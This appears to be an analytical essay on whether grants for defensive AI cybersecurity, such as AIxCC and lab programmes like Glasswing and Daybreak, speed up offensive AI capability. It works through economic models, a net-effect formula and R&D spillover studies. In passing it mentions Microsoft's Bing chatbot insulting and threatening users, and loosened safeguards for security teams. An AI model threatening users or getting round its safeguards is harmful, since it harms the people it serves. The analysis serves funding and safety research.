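Here w is the price of a unit of use, such as a million tokens, and c is the cost of supplying it. X₁ to Xₙ are the amounts the n sectors buy, and C(z) is the cost of developing a model of quality z. The maker keeps improving the model until a further improvement would cost more than it would earn. If better defensive tools lead defenders to buy more whenever the model improves, each improvement earns more, and the maker develops a better model than it otherwise would. Other sectors then have a reason to improve their own tools and buy more, which raises the return on quality again.

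Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that everyone invests too little, because no sector takes account of the gains its purchases create for the others. They treated these gains as beneficial, but attackers also use general models, so a funder worried about offence would count some of the gains as harms.

The model gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on how much of the maker's profit comes from defenders. Suppose an improvement would earn a lab an extra $1 billion, of which $10 million would come from defenders. Grants that doubled that $10 million would increase the lab's gain from the improvement by only 1%.

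The core assumption may not always hold for defensive tools either. A good harness can get strong results from a cheap model, which reduces the need for an expensive one. Improving the harness could therefore lower the return on improving the general model.

### Integrated circuits

The integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one piece of silicon, is the clearest case of defence demand building a general industry. Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor developed the first ones in 1958 and 1959. Early chips cost far more than the separate parts they replaced, but NASA bought them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer and the US Air Force bought them for the Minuteman II missile because they were small, light and reliable. The economist John Tilton compiled figures for the following years in a 1971 study of the industry.

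| Year | Average price | US production | Share bought for defence and space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | $41 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $5.05 | $148 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | 37% |

The average price of chips fell by 95% in six years. The government's share of the market also fell, but its purchases grew from $4 million to about $115 million because the market was growing fast. By 1968 other customers were buying almost $200 million of chips a year. Government orders had paid for much of the manufacturing experience that made chips cheap enough for these customers.

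Commercial demand would probably have taken longer to do the same. IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964, used a more conservative design that mounted separate transistors on small ceramic modules. But Fairchild was already cutting prices sharply to win commercial customers, so the industry was not simply waiting for the government.

Defenders don't have nearly this much influence over general models. In 1962 the government was the entire market for integrated circuits, and it paid prices that hardly anyone else would. General models already have customers in almost every industry, and labs would keep improving them even if security teams bought nothing. The comparison works better for narrow skills that few other customers pay for, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack to prove that the flaw is serious.

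### Who paid for the models in AIxCC

In AIxCC, the labs first subsidized the defenders. By DARPA's figures, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits worth $1.05 million in total for the final, after smaller donations for the semifinal. Credits cost a lab less than their face value, since it covers only the cost of running the model. But they bring in no revenue and use computing power that the lab could have sold or used itself.

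The teams may have bought more access once their credits ran out. At an illustrative price of $2 per million, the 100 billion tokens Team Atlanta used on one OpenAI model would have cost $200,000, four times what OpenAI donated to the team for the final. At 50 cents per million, the donation would have covered them all. OpenAI's list price for GPT-4o-mini, the small model the team found so useful, was 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. Kim does not name the model behind the 100 billion tokens, so OpenAI may have earned anywhere from nothing to well over $100,000 from the team.

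Prize money could also pay for access to models. The competition's prizes totaled more than $29 million (DARPA, 2025). If the teams had spent 5% of that on model access, the labs would have received about $1.5 million, somewhat more than they donated for the final. No team appears to have published its full development costs, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

The credits probably mattered more as free samples. They let security researchers learn what the models could do at almost no cost to themselves, and some of those researchers now work on products that use the models every day. Kim's group at Microsoft, for example, runs MDASH partly on OpenAI's models. Spending on models for these products could easily exceed what the teams spent during the competition, although Microsoft would have been a large user of OpenAI's models without the credits.

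### How much defenders buy in 2026

The labs expanded their support for defenders in 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that loosened restrictions on security work for users who verified their identity. In April, *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

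Two larger or broader offers followed. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a fund for open-source security. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised support for organisations with little money for security, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks.

| Programme | Start | Announced support |
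|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | February 2026 | $10 million in credits |
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations |
| Defender Advantage Fund (Anthropic) | August 2026 | $35 million in credits |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI) | September 2026 | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support |

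These commitments add up to about $1.15 billion, but almost 90% of that comes from OpenAI's $1 billion announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that OpenAI has not given a list price to measure the discount against. The $1 billion is therefore a poor guide to what the programme costs OpenAI or how much defenders will use. Glasswing's credits equal about 0.15% of the $65 billion that Anthropic had raised shortly before expanding the project, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries*.

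The table also measures what labs give away, not what defenders buy. Neither lab appears to publish the share of its revenue that comes from security work. Even the labs would find that share hard to work out, because much of this work looks like any other use of a model. Anthropic, for example, bills its business customers for security scans as ordinary token use. Both labs also reach defenders through other companies' products. OpenAI lists more than 35 products and services that use its security models, and Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into theirs.

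A defensive project that runs only the strongest models could pass a large part of its grant on to a lab. Once the Glasswing credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40 for a later and stronger version, a fall of 68%. Assuming ten input tokens for every output token, a project that used as many tokens as Team Atlanta did on its main OpenAI model would pay about $3.4 million for Mythos Preview or $1.1 million for Mythos 5.2.

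It is uncertain how much subsidised use will turn into paid use. OpenAI wants organisations to use its $1 billion within six months, and it chose them partly because they have small budgets. The Next Web notes that a rural water authority with a better scanner still has the same two engineers to act on the results. Many such organisations may stop using the models when the subsidy ends. Others may have built their security work around one company's model by then and pay to keep using it. Large companies such as JPMorganChase and Apple, both Glasswing partners, can afford the full price, but they would probably have bought strong models for security anyway.

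The subsidies have also paid for repairs to open-source software. OpenAI reported that its work with open-source projects, backed by $17 million in credits and direct support, had produced 858 findings and 263 patches, and that the projects had accepted 143 of the patches. OpenAI supports Trail of Bits, among other companies, in this work.

### What defenders pay labs to improve

Defenders' money supports the same models that other customers use. Anthropic's publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 and its Mythos 5.2, which only approved organisations can use, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic also attributes Mythos Preview's security skills to its general strength in programming and reasoning. Most of the money behind those skills therefore probably came from customers with no special interest in security, or was spent in expectation of such customers.

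Unlike most customers, though, defenders want a model that will examine malware, build a working attack to test a patch, and refuse fewer of their requests. Anthropic now offers approved security teams three levels of access, all of which block fewer requests. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, offers general models for common defensive tasks and specialised security models for more sensitive ones. Labs earn money from these offers only if the models are good at work that attackers also want done, so even a small amount of defensive revenue could influence which skills a lab improves.

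Test scores can't show whether this is happening. Anthropic's score rose from 61.7% with Mythos 5.1 to 76.3% with Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out simulated attacks from start to finish. The public version of the same model also improved at programming, from 32.4% to 49.1% on one demanding test, so better general skills could explain both gains.

Demand from defenders could make models safer as well. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the US national security think tank CNAS, argues that the relative size of a lab's markets will shape what it develops. It predicts that governments and businesses will be more risk-averse than consumers and so will demand more safety and security. It also recommends that governments use their purchases to encourage safe products. Some security products already limit what users can do. Anthropic's scanner, for example,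 returns a list of flaws and suggested patches without giving the customer direct access to Mythos, and a person has to approve every patch.

This argument applies to hospitals or banks that buy a finished security product, because they have no use for an unrestricted model. It is weaker for specialist security teams, who need the model to do dangerous things. AIxCC-style projects are more like these teams than like hospitals or banks.

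### When a small model does most of the work

Defenders don't need the strongest model for everything. In MDASH, Microsoft's small MAI-Cyber-1-Flash handles up to 90% of tasks and GPT-5.4 handles the rest. Suleyman and Gallot report that this combination costs half as much as MDASH's previous best setup, which used three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, a smaller version of it and GPT-5.3 Codex.

Suppose a scan used to cost $100, all of it for OpenAI's models, and now costs $50 for GPT-5.4 and Microsoft's small model together. If the small model costs $10, spending on OpenAI's models has fallen by 60%, to $40 a scan. This drop is smaller than the 90/10 split might suggest, because the hardest tasks use the most expensive model and probably need more tokens.

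Lower costs could also lead to more scanning. Suleyman and Gallot describe token cost as "the real constraint for defenders", which suggests that many of them would scan more if they could afford it. With the invented numbers above, spending on OpenAI's models would return to its old level if Microsoft ran two and a half times as many scans. An increase of that size is plausible because Microsoft is already adding MDASH to its developers' process for checking and releasing software.

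A cheaper setup may also leave labs with a strong incentive to improve their best models. Customers who still pay for GPT-5.4 do so for the 10% of tasks that the small model cannot handle, where quality matters most. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's economic model, investment depends on how much more customers would buy if the technology were better. Defenders could therefore buy fewer tokens from a frontier lab and still reward it for getting better at the hardest flaws.

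Switching to small models may reduce one lab's revenue but send the money to another developer of general models, as happens when MDASH uses Microsoft's model instead of OpenAI's. A project that runs a small, freely downloadable model on its own servers comes closer to removing demand for these developers' models, though it still rents or buys computing power.

### How defensive successes advertise general models

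Publicity from a defensive project can influence far more spending than the project's own use of tokens. Defensive successes make especially good publicity because the results are easy to understand and few people object to the purpose. After AIxCC, DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, said that people involved had "moved from AI skeptics to advocates and adopters". Anthropic later mentioned the competition when it explained why it had worked on Claude's ability to find and repair flaws. That is the most direct evidence that AIxCC influenced a frontier lab's priorities, although Anthropic had many other reasons to improve at programming and security.

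Project Glasswing attracted much more attention. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Google and Microsoft, which both develop competing models, were among the partners that could try Mythos Preview.

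OpenAI soon had a rival offer, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described as a direct challenge to Mythos. OpenAI's announced support for defenders grew from $10 million in February to $1 billion in September. Competition probably explains some of this growth, but OpenAI had launched Trusted Access two months before Glasswing, and it says the larger programme is a response to the expected spread of AI-enabled attacks. The Next Web adds that both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them an interest in showing that they could handle dangerous capabilities responsibly.

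Publicity can also mislead people about what a model contributed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined 21 notable organisations and found that the number of serious flaws they published rose after Glasswing began, to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warns that the organisations may have found more flaws because they were spending more on the search, with Anthropic's help. A security start-up said that some small, downloadable models could also recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

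The stronger evidence of a leap concerned attacks. Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen security tests, most of which measure the ability to exploit flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months). A programme presented as defensive thus drew attention to a model whose clearest advance was in building attacks.

Company test results need similar care. MDASH scored 96% on CyberGym, about ten points above the best competing model in Microsoft's chart, but that score counts any crash as a success. Suleyman and Gallot's note on scoring gives 90.4% when at least one of the system's attempts must trigger a known flaw, and 86.3% when the system must choose a single attempt. If the competitors' scores used the strictest rule, MDASH's lead was less than one point. Investors and customers who saw only the chart could easily have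 given the product too much credit.

Publicity reaches people who want to restrict dangerous models as well as people who want to buy them. CNAS cites Mythos as evidence that the risks of misuse are no longer hypothetical, and Anthropic discussed the model with US officials. A defensive demonstration could therefore hasten both investment and regulation, and there is no good measure yet of which it affects more.

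### The dispute over training from human feedback

The most complete argument about this kind of publicity concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, the safety technique that helped turn language models into a mass-market product. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. The first model then learns to produce answers that the second one rates highly. OpenAI used this technique to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

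Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that it fixed basic problems and so helped researchers move on to harder ones. Christiano thought RLHF had little effect on AI progress, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano also argued that holding it back might have let people underestimate AI for longer, leading to a more sudden jump when they noticed.

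Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed strongly in the comments. Habryka thought human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier models, and therefore deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and Habryka estimated that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Habryka also doubted that others would have developed the technique so soon. Apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, no lab that focused on making models more capable had built its own version.

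Christiano gave other explanations for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary users and had made it much easier to try, and it revealed progress that the public had not noticed. He argued that the public would soon have noticed anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. Another commenter also attributed most of the excitement to a chat window that was free and easy to use. Christiano also objected that if every event in AI received as much credit for investment as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the actual investment.

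Habryka and Christiano moved closer when they compared numbers. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size. They still disagreed about how much sooner it would bring very capable AI. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed such AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected money attracted by ChatGPT to go more directly into powerful general models than other AI spending, perhaps speeding them up three to five times as much per dollar. Habryka also worried that a race between two very large companies would make regulation harder, but another commenter thought such companies might welcome rules that hurt their smaller competitors.

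These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to human feedback, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect, which would make human feedback's share much smaller. In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that all of his work on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

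The main factual question is how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Two versions of its earlier model offer a partial test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions, including the data.

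In February 2023 Habryka pointed to an apparently better test, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney and had insulted and threatened users. Another forum member guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next-best methods instead of human feedback. If so, Habryka argued, those methods had produced a chatbot that a company could not sell. This argument depends on a guess about the training. Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in its underlying model, since Microsoft later confirmed that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4.

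Later research supports Christiano in part. In May 2023 a team led by researchers at Meta released LIMA, a language model trained on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without human feedback. People judged its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time, so good examples can produce a helpful chatbot. But the test used a few hundred fairly ordinary questions, and the Bing episode suggests that a public product also has to cope with people who try to make it misbehave. One commenter had made this point about average test scores. Human feedback probably made the most commercial difference in handling such people.

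A commenter in the discussion also argued that if others would have developed the technique anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if they would not have, the work did harm by making AI more capable. This objection applies to any defensive project. Christiano replied that developing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter a great deal, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This reply is correct, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. A funder cannot credit a technique with two years of earlier protection and then dismiss its effect on capabilities because someone else would have developed it within months.

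The question was still unsettled in 2026, when Ryan Kidd of MATS was evenly divided on it. Christiano thought the case against safety researchers helping to train large language models was stronger than the case against human feedback itself. If he was right, skilled people moving into the labs would be a larger concern than the publicity.

I think Christiano is probably closer on the size of the effect, because several companies already had strong language models and would have found some way to make them popular. Even Habryka's higher estimate is a matter of months, and that is for a product that reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. Hardly any defensive project will attract a comparable audience, and by 2026 few investors still needed a demonstration that general models were valuable. A defensive project is more likely to change minds about a specific skill, as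 Glasswing did with hacking, because customers and competitors may not yet know how good models have become at it.

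## Estimating the net effect of one grant

A funder needs a common unit to compare the three routes with one another and with the defence that a grant pays for, and time works reasonably well. Suppose attackers will eventually get a new AI capability, such as automatic exploitation of software flaws, that lets them do more harm than older tools do. A grant that brings this capability forward by an hour causes roughly one extra hour of the additional harm. Preventing 1% of the additional harm for 100 hours would offset this. The funder can therefore compare spillovers and defensive gains in hours without knowing how much damage an hour of attacks does.

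### The formula

The net effect of a grant is:

N = D − S

S = P + I + M − A − O

P, I, M and A each equal T × p × u × v, and D equals r × h × u.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Net effect in hours, positive if defenders gain |
| D | Defensive gain |
| S | Total spillover |
| P, I, M | Spillovers through people, published information, and the market for models |
| A | Absorption |
| O | Overlap: gains to offence that appear under more than one route |
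| T | Size of the transfer, in years of work, datasets or millions of dollars |
| p | Chance that the transfer reaches general models or attackers |
| u | Share of the effect that would not have happened anyway |
| v | Value to offence: hours by which one unit brings the capability forward |
| r | Share of the additional harm that the project prevents |
| h | Hours for which the protection lasts |

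For absorption, T is the time engineers spend on the defensive project, p is the chance that they would otherwise have worked on general models or attack tools, and u is the share of their work a lab could not replace by hiring someone else. These definitions split the one-person talent formula into separate terms for absorption and later work, both in the same unit as the other routes.

### A $10 million project

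This example uses an invented project that spends $10 million over two years. Its ten engineers build a tool that repairs software flaws, publish a dataset of training tasks, and buy $1 million of access to general models. Every input in the table is an assumption. "Low" and "high" refer to the size of the spillover, so absorption is largest in the low case.

| Hours | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
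| People (P) | 40 × 5% × 25% × 0.2 = 0.1 | 40 × 20% × 50% × 0.5 = 2 | 40 × 40% × 75% × 5 = 60 |
| Dataset (I) | 1 × 20% × 10% × 1 = 0.02 | 1 × 50% × 25% × 8 = 1 | 1 × 80% × 50% × 60 = 24 |
| Model access (M) | 1 × 25% × 25% × 0.01 = 0.0006 | 1 × 50% × 50% × 0.05 = 0.01 | 1 × 75% × 80% × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Absorption (A) | 20 × 30% × 50% × 0.2 = 0.6 | 20 × 10% × 50% × 0.5 = 0.5 | 20 × 2% × 50% × 0.5 = 0.1 |
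| Overlap (O), a quarter of I | 0.005 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Total spillover (S) | −0.5 | 2.3 | 78.2 |
| Defensive gain (D) | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Net effect (N) | 9.2 | 6.5 | −69.4 |

The 40 engineer-years are four years of later work by each of the ten engineers. As a rough estimate, if 10,000 equally productive people develop general models and progress is proportional to their work, one person's year brings progress forward by a ten-thousandth of a year, or 0.88 hours. The middle case uses 0.5 hours because progress also depends on computing power. If only 1,000 people had the relevant skill, the same calculation, including the reduction for computing power, would give the high case's figure of about 5 hours.

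The middle case assumes the dataset is worth 16 of these engineer-years. The high figure of 60 hours is based on a forecast about a much larger event. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect and found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

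For model access, p is the share of each payment that the lab can spend on development after paying to run the model. If labs spent $100 billion a year on development, another $1 million would speed them up by about five minutes. The middle case uses three minutes, and the high case allows for publicity that attracts ten times as much money as the project spends.

The estimate of the defensive gain assumes that the project prevents 0.1% of the additional harm for two years (17,520 hours), and that half of this would not have been prevented anyway. If the additional harm came to $10 billion a year, each hour of it would amount to about $1.1 million. The project would then prevent $10 million of damage, which equals its cost, and its spillovers would cause $2.6 million of damage. The net benefit of $7.4 million would be less than the project's cost, so spillovers can make a grant poor value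 even when it helps defenders on balance.

The high case is hard to believe for general models. It implies that one small project speeds up offence by more than three days, a larger effect than Lifland estimates for delaying a leading lab's main training run by six weeks. The high case is less implausible for a narrow skill that few people have, but it still requires every assumption to be unfavourable at once.

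### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Net effect (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm the project prevents | 0.02% to 0.5% | −0.5 to 41.5 |
| Value of a trained engineer's year | 5 to 0.2 hours | −11.5 to 7.7 |
| Value of the dataset | 60 hours to 1 hour | 1.6 to 7.2 |
| Chance that an engineer moves to general models or attack tools | 40% to 5% | 4.5 to 8.0 |
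| Chance that an engineer would otherwise have done such work | 2% to 30% | 6.1 to 7.5 |
| Value of $1 million to labs | 0.5 to 0.01 hours | 6.4 to 6.5 |

The estimate depends most on how effective the project itself is, so a funder who is unsure whether a tool will get flaws repaired should settle that before considering spillovers. Among the spillover assumptions, the value of a trained engineer's year changes the estimate most, and that value depends mainly on how rare the skill is. The net effect becomes negative if the value exceeds about 2.1 hours, roughly four times the middle assumption, or if the project prevents only a quarter as much harm as assumed.

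Spending on model access hardly affects the estimate, even with a generous allowance for publicity. But these results depend on the invented ranges. A project that spent most of its budget on model access, or whose success drew a whole industry's attention to a new skill, would need different ranges.

### Timing

The harm from each hour of earlier offence depends on what defenders have done by then, which the estimate has so far ignored. Suppose a spillover lets attackers exploit a certain flaw from May instead of June. This does no harm if everyone has installed the repair by March, but if everyone installs it in September, attackers have four months to use the flaw instead of three.

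Most repairs spread gradually. Suppose that each month after a repair's release, half of the organisations that are still vulnerable install it. If an attack comes two months after the release instead of three, 25% of organisations are still vulnerable instead of 12.5%. If it comes immediately instead of after one month, 100% are vulnerable instead of 50%. The same one-month shift exposes four times as many additional organisations in the second case, because defenders had less of a head start.

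A funder can allow for this by multiplying S by a timing factor. The factor is zero if the defence is fully in place before attackers can use the new capability, and above one if attackers adopt the capability faster than defenders install fixes. In the middle case above, a factor of about 3.9 would make spillovers cancel the defensive gain.

Defenders' head start currently seems to be only months long. Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls a differential access programme, tried to create a head start by giving selected companies Claude Mythos Preview. But according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the UK AI Security Institute judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was only four to seven months behind the frontier in June 2026. The attacks with Claude Code and other commercial AI services showed that defenders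 have already lost their head start in some skills.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, used simple mathematical models to study the race between patching and exploitation. They found that better discovery of flaws could help attackers more than defenders, and that installing patches faster could matter more than automating the writing of either patches or exploits. Under the formula, a project that helps organisations install patches therefore has a better net effect in two ways. It prevents more harm directly, and it lowers the timing factor on its own spillovers.

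There is also an argument that earlier danger can be a good thing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model catastrophes that kill everyone or do comparable permanent damage. Let L be the level of technology, δ(L) the risk per year at that level, and g(L) the speed at which technology passes through it. Total risk is then:

X = ∫ δ(L) / g(L) dL

If faster progress only shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level, it reduces the total risk, X, and so raises the chance of survival, which is e^(−X).

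The conclusion can reverse if safety policy improves on a fixed timetable. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the yearly risk is L / (1 + t)², where t is time in years and the denominator represents improving policy. If L grows as (1 + t)^0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology advances too fast for the policy, with L growing as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. They find that acceleration is safer when policy responds optimally to new dangers, but few funders can count on that.

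In the model, the effect is also ambiguous when technology first speeds up and then slows down by a matching amount. Many spillovers follow this pattern, because they give developers something the developers would soon have built themselves. The model therefore gives a funder no general reason to treat earlier offence as harmless.

The forum post *In favor of accelerating problems you’re trying to solve* argues less formally that weak early versions of a danger prompt society to prepare, as the image generator Stable Diffusion did by making people take the threat of faked pictures more seriously. A commenter replies that this strategy works best if people know where the real danger begins and can stop before they reach it, but that people can do neither. The argument is more convincing for a public demonstration than for most spillovers, since people are rarely warned of a danger when an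 engineer changes jobs or a lab uses a dataset.

### What medical research grants produced

No study has measured these spillovers for defensive AI, but economists have traced what other public research money produced outside its intended purpose. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied 153,076 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made between 1980 and 2005. It linked the grants to scientific papers, and the papers to patents that companies obtained up to 2012.

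The NIH may give more money to fields where companies were about to make progress anyway, so a simple comparison would mislead. Azoulay and colleagues therefore used the way the agency chooses which applications to fund. Committees rank applications within each scientific field, and each NIH institute funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good.

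Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff and assumed that, on average, half of each research area's applications in that group would be funded. For example, if an area had five such applications for $2 million each, its expected funding was $5 million. If three succeeded, the area received $6 million, a windfall of $1 million that had little to do with its promise. The researchers then checked whether areas with windfalls later produced more patents.

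*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting: Evidence from NIH Funding Rules* estimates that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more private patents. The standard error is 1.37, so the 95% range runs from about zero to 5.4. A 2015 draft by Azoulay and colleagues gave 2.3, and a National Bureau of Economic Research summary from the same year, *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting*, gave 3.1. The count includes all related patents in an area, even those that did not cite NIH work, so the total would not have risen if public money had merely replaced private research.

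More than half of the additional patents were mainly for diseases other than the one the funding targeted. Giving a grant a narrow purpose may not prevent this. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) describes a related study by Danielle Li, Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat, which found that applied grants contributed to patents about as often as basic ones.

The method has limits that matter for defensive AI. Windfalls go to scientists who have already applied, so the main estimate misses people whom a large new programme attracts into a field, as AIxCC did. The effects can also be slow to appear, and only about 20% of the grants from 1980 to 1985 had produced research cited in a patent within ten years. Important results were rare even after 20 years, when less than 5% of grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug.

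### What military research spending produced

Moretti and colleagues' study of military research, which also bears on absorption, measures private spending instead of patents. "Defence" in the study covers the armed forces, including weapons, so the study isn't specifically about protective technology. The researchers predicted each industry's military research funding from the national military research budget and from how the United States and France had divided such funding among industries. They then compared changes in the predicted funding with what companies spent the following year.

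At the industry level, private research rises by about 5% for 10% more public funding, much more than the 1.2% for an individual French company that receives the money. A funder has to convert these percentages into money to apply them to a grant, and the result varies widely.

| Setting | Extra private research per unit of public money |
|---|---|
| Average industry in the OECD data | $6 per $1 |
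| Average French company | €0.85 per €1 |
| US aerospace, 2002 | About $0.64 per $1 |

The average industry gets little public money compared with what companies spend, so a given sum is a larger percentage increase there than in US aerospace, which gets a lot. ITIF (2019), a US think tank, used the first draft's lower estimate of 4.3% and concluded that each dollar of military research funding in 2004 had led to about a dollar of private research. By these ratios, a $10 million grant could lead to between $6 million and $60 million of private research.

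Moretti and colleagues also found that when a government spent more on an industry's research, companies in that industry in other countries usually spent more too. A funder who counts only domestic effects could therefore miss part of the spillover.

The main doubt is about why companies spent more. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, an aircraft maker might have increased its research because it expected more military orders. The researchers found that military purchases and wages, which also rise with demand, did not predict private research, but they say they cannot completely rule out expected demand as an explanation.

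### Why patents and private spending are poor stand-ins

Neither study can supply the value v in the formula. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, which matters greatly to a drug company. AI developers depend more on secrecy, computing power, data and fast releases, and much of what spreads between them never appears in a patent. Patents also take years to obtain, and a general model can overtake a specialised tool in months.

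Private spending measures effort, not results. An extra $10 million could pay for a better attack tool, a better defence, or higher salaries for the same engineers. Neither private spending nor patent counts distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. When research funded for one disease leads to a patent for another, for example, the spillover is usually welcome.

The studies are more useful for estimating u, the share that would not have happened without the grant. In both, public money added to private research rather than simply replacing it, which is evidence against assuming that u is close to zero. The share may still be lower for defensive AI than for medicine in the 1980s and 1990s, because AI labs now spend so much that they would probably do more of the funded work without a grant.

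### Double counting

When a team joins a lab and brings experience of its own published dataset, a funder can easily count the same gain under both people and data. Suppose the team alone would advance offensive capability by seven hours and the dataset alone by four, but the two together would advance it by nine. Adding the separate effects gives eleven hours, two more than the combined effect, so the overlap O is two hours.

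The overlap, O, can also be negative. If the dataset is almost useless without the team that understands it, the two together could be worth more than the sum of their separate values. O is positive when the team and the data can substitute for each other.

The way credit is divided among funding sources can change an estimate severalfold. Azoulay and colleagues studied patents that cited NIH research, many of which drew on work from several NIH areas. When they divided the credit for each patent equally among the areas, $10 million of funding was associated with 2.5 patents. When they gave every area full credit, the figure was 18.4. They thought full credit was probably unreasonable because it treats every contribution as essential.

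Funders can make the same mistake when they support the same project. The US National Science Foundation and several military agencies supported ARVO, the archive of reproducible software flaws. If each funder counts the whole defensive gain but only its own share of the offensive spillover, each will overestimate the net benefit. Each should use the same rule to apportion both the gain and the spillover, or estimate what would have changed if it alone had withdrawn.

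### Many small grants

One grant's spillover may be too small to notice, but a programme can make dozens of grants. A hundred projects like the middle case would bring offensive capability forward by about nine days and give defenders gains worth about 36 days. The balance between these effects would be the same as for one project only if every part of the estimate grew in proportion to the number of projects, which is unlikely.

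Defensive gains probably shrink as projects find the same flaws, which Linux's maintainers have already seen in bug reports. The hundredth dataset also adds less to a general model than the first. The talent spillover is harder to predict. More trained engineers make the skill less rare, so each one is less valuable, but a larger pool may also lead a company to start a team it could not have staffed before.

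A small shift can also matter more when it is repeated. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to study a rule that labs wait before using each new AI system for their own research. In that analysis, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, because the wait applies to every new system. Lifland's figure for a single six-week training delay was two to three days. The comparison is rough because the milestones and kinds of delay differ, but it suggests that a steady supply of engineers or training tasks deserves more attention than one release of the same size. A funder should therefore estimate spillovers for a whole programme, and then estimate what each further grant adds.

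### Whether the estimate is too uncertain to use

One objection is that the example's answer ranges from a gain of nine hours to a loss of 69, so the formula can justify almost any decision. Multiplying four guesses also compounds their errors, so if each could be off by a factor of three, the product could be off by a factor of 81. People may also trust a guess expressed as a number when they would have questioned the same guess in words.

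The objection is right about the total. Azoulay and colleagues had data on more than 150,000 grants and still declined to give a single rate of return because it "might convey a false sense of confidence". A funder with one project and no such data should not report a net effect of 6.5 hours.

But a funder who refuses to estimate S and D still makes assumptions about them. Ignoring spillovers in effect assumes that S is zero, and rejecting a project because of them assumes that S is larger than D. Writing down the assumptions at least lets other people dispute them. CSET's *Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a summary of Lohn and Jackson's work, recommends using simple models to clarify basic assumptions and guide investment.

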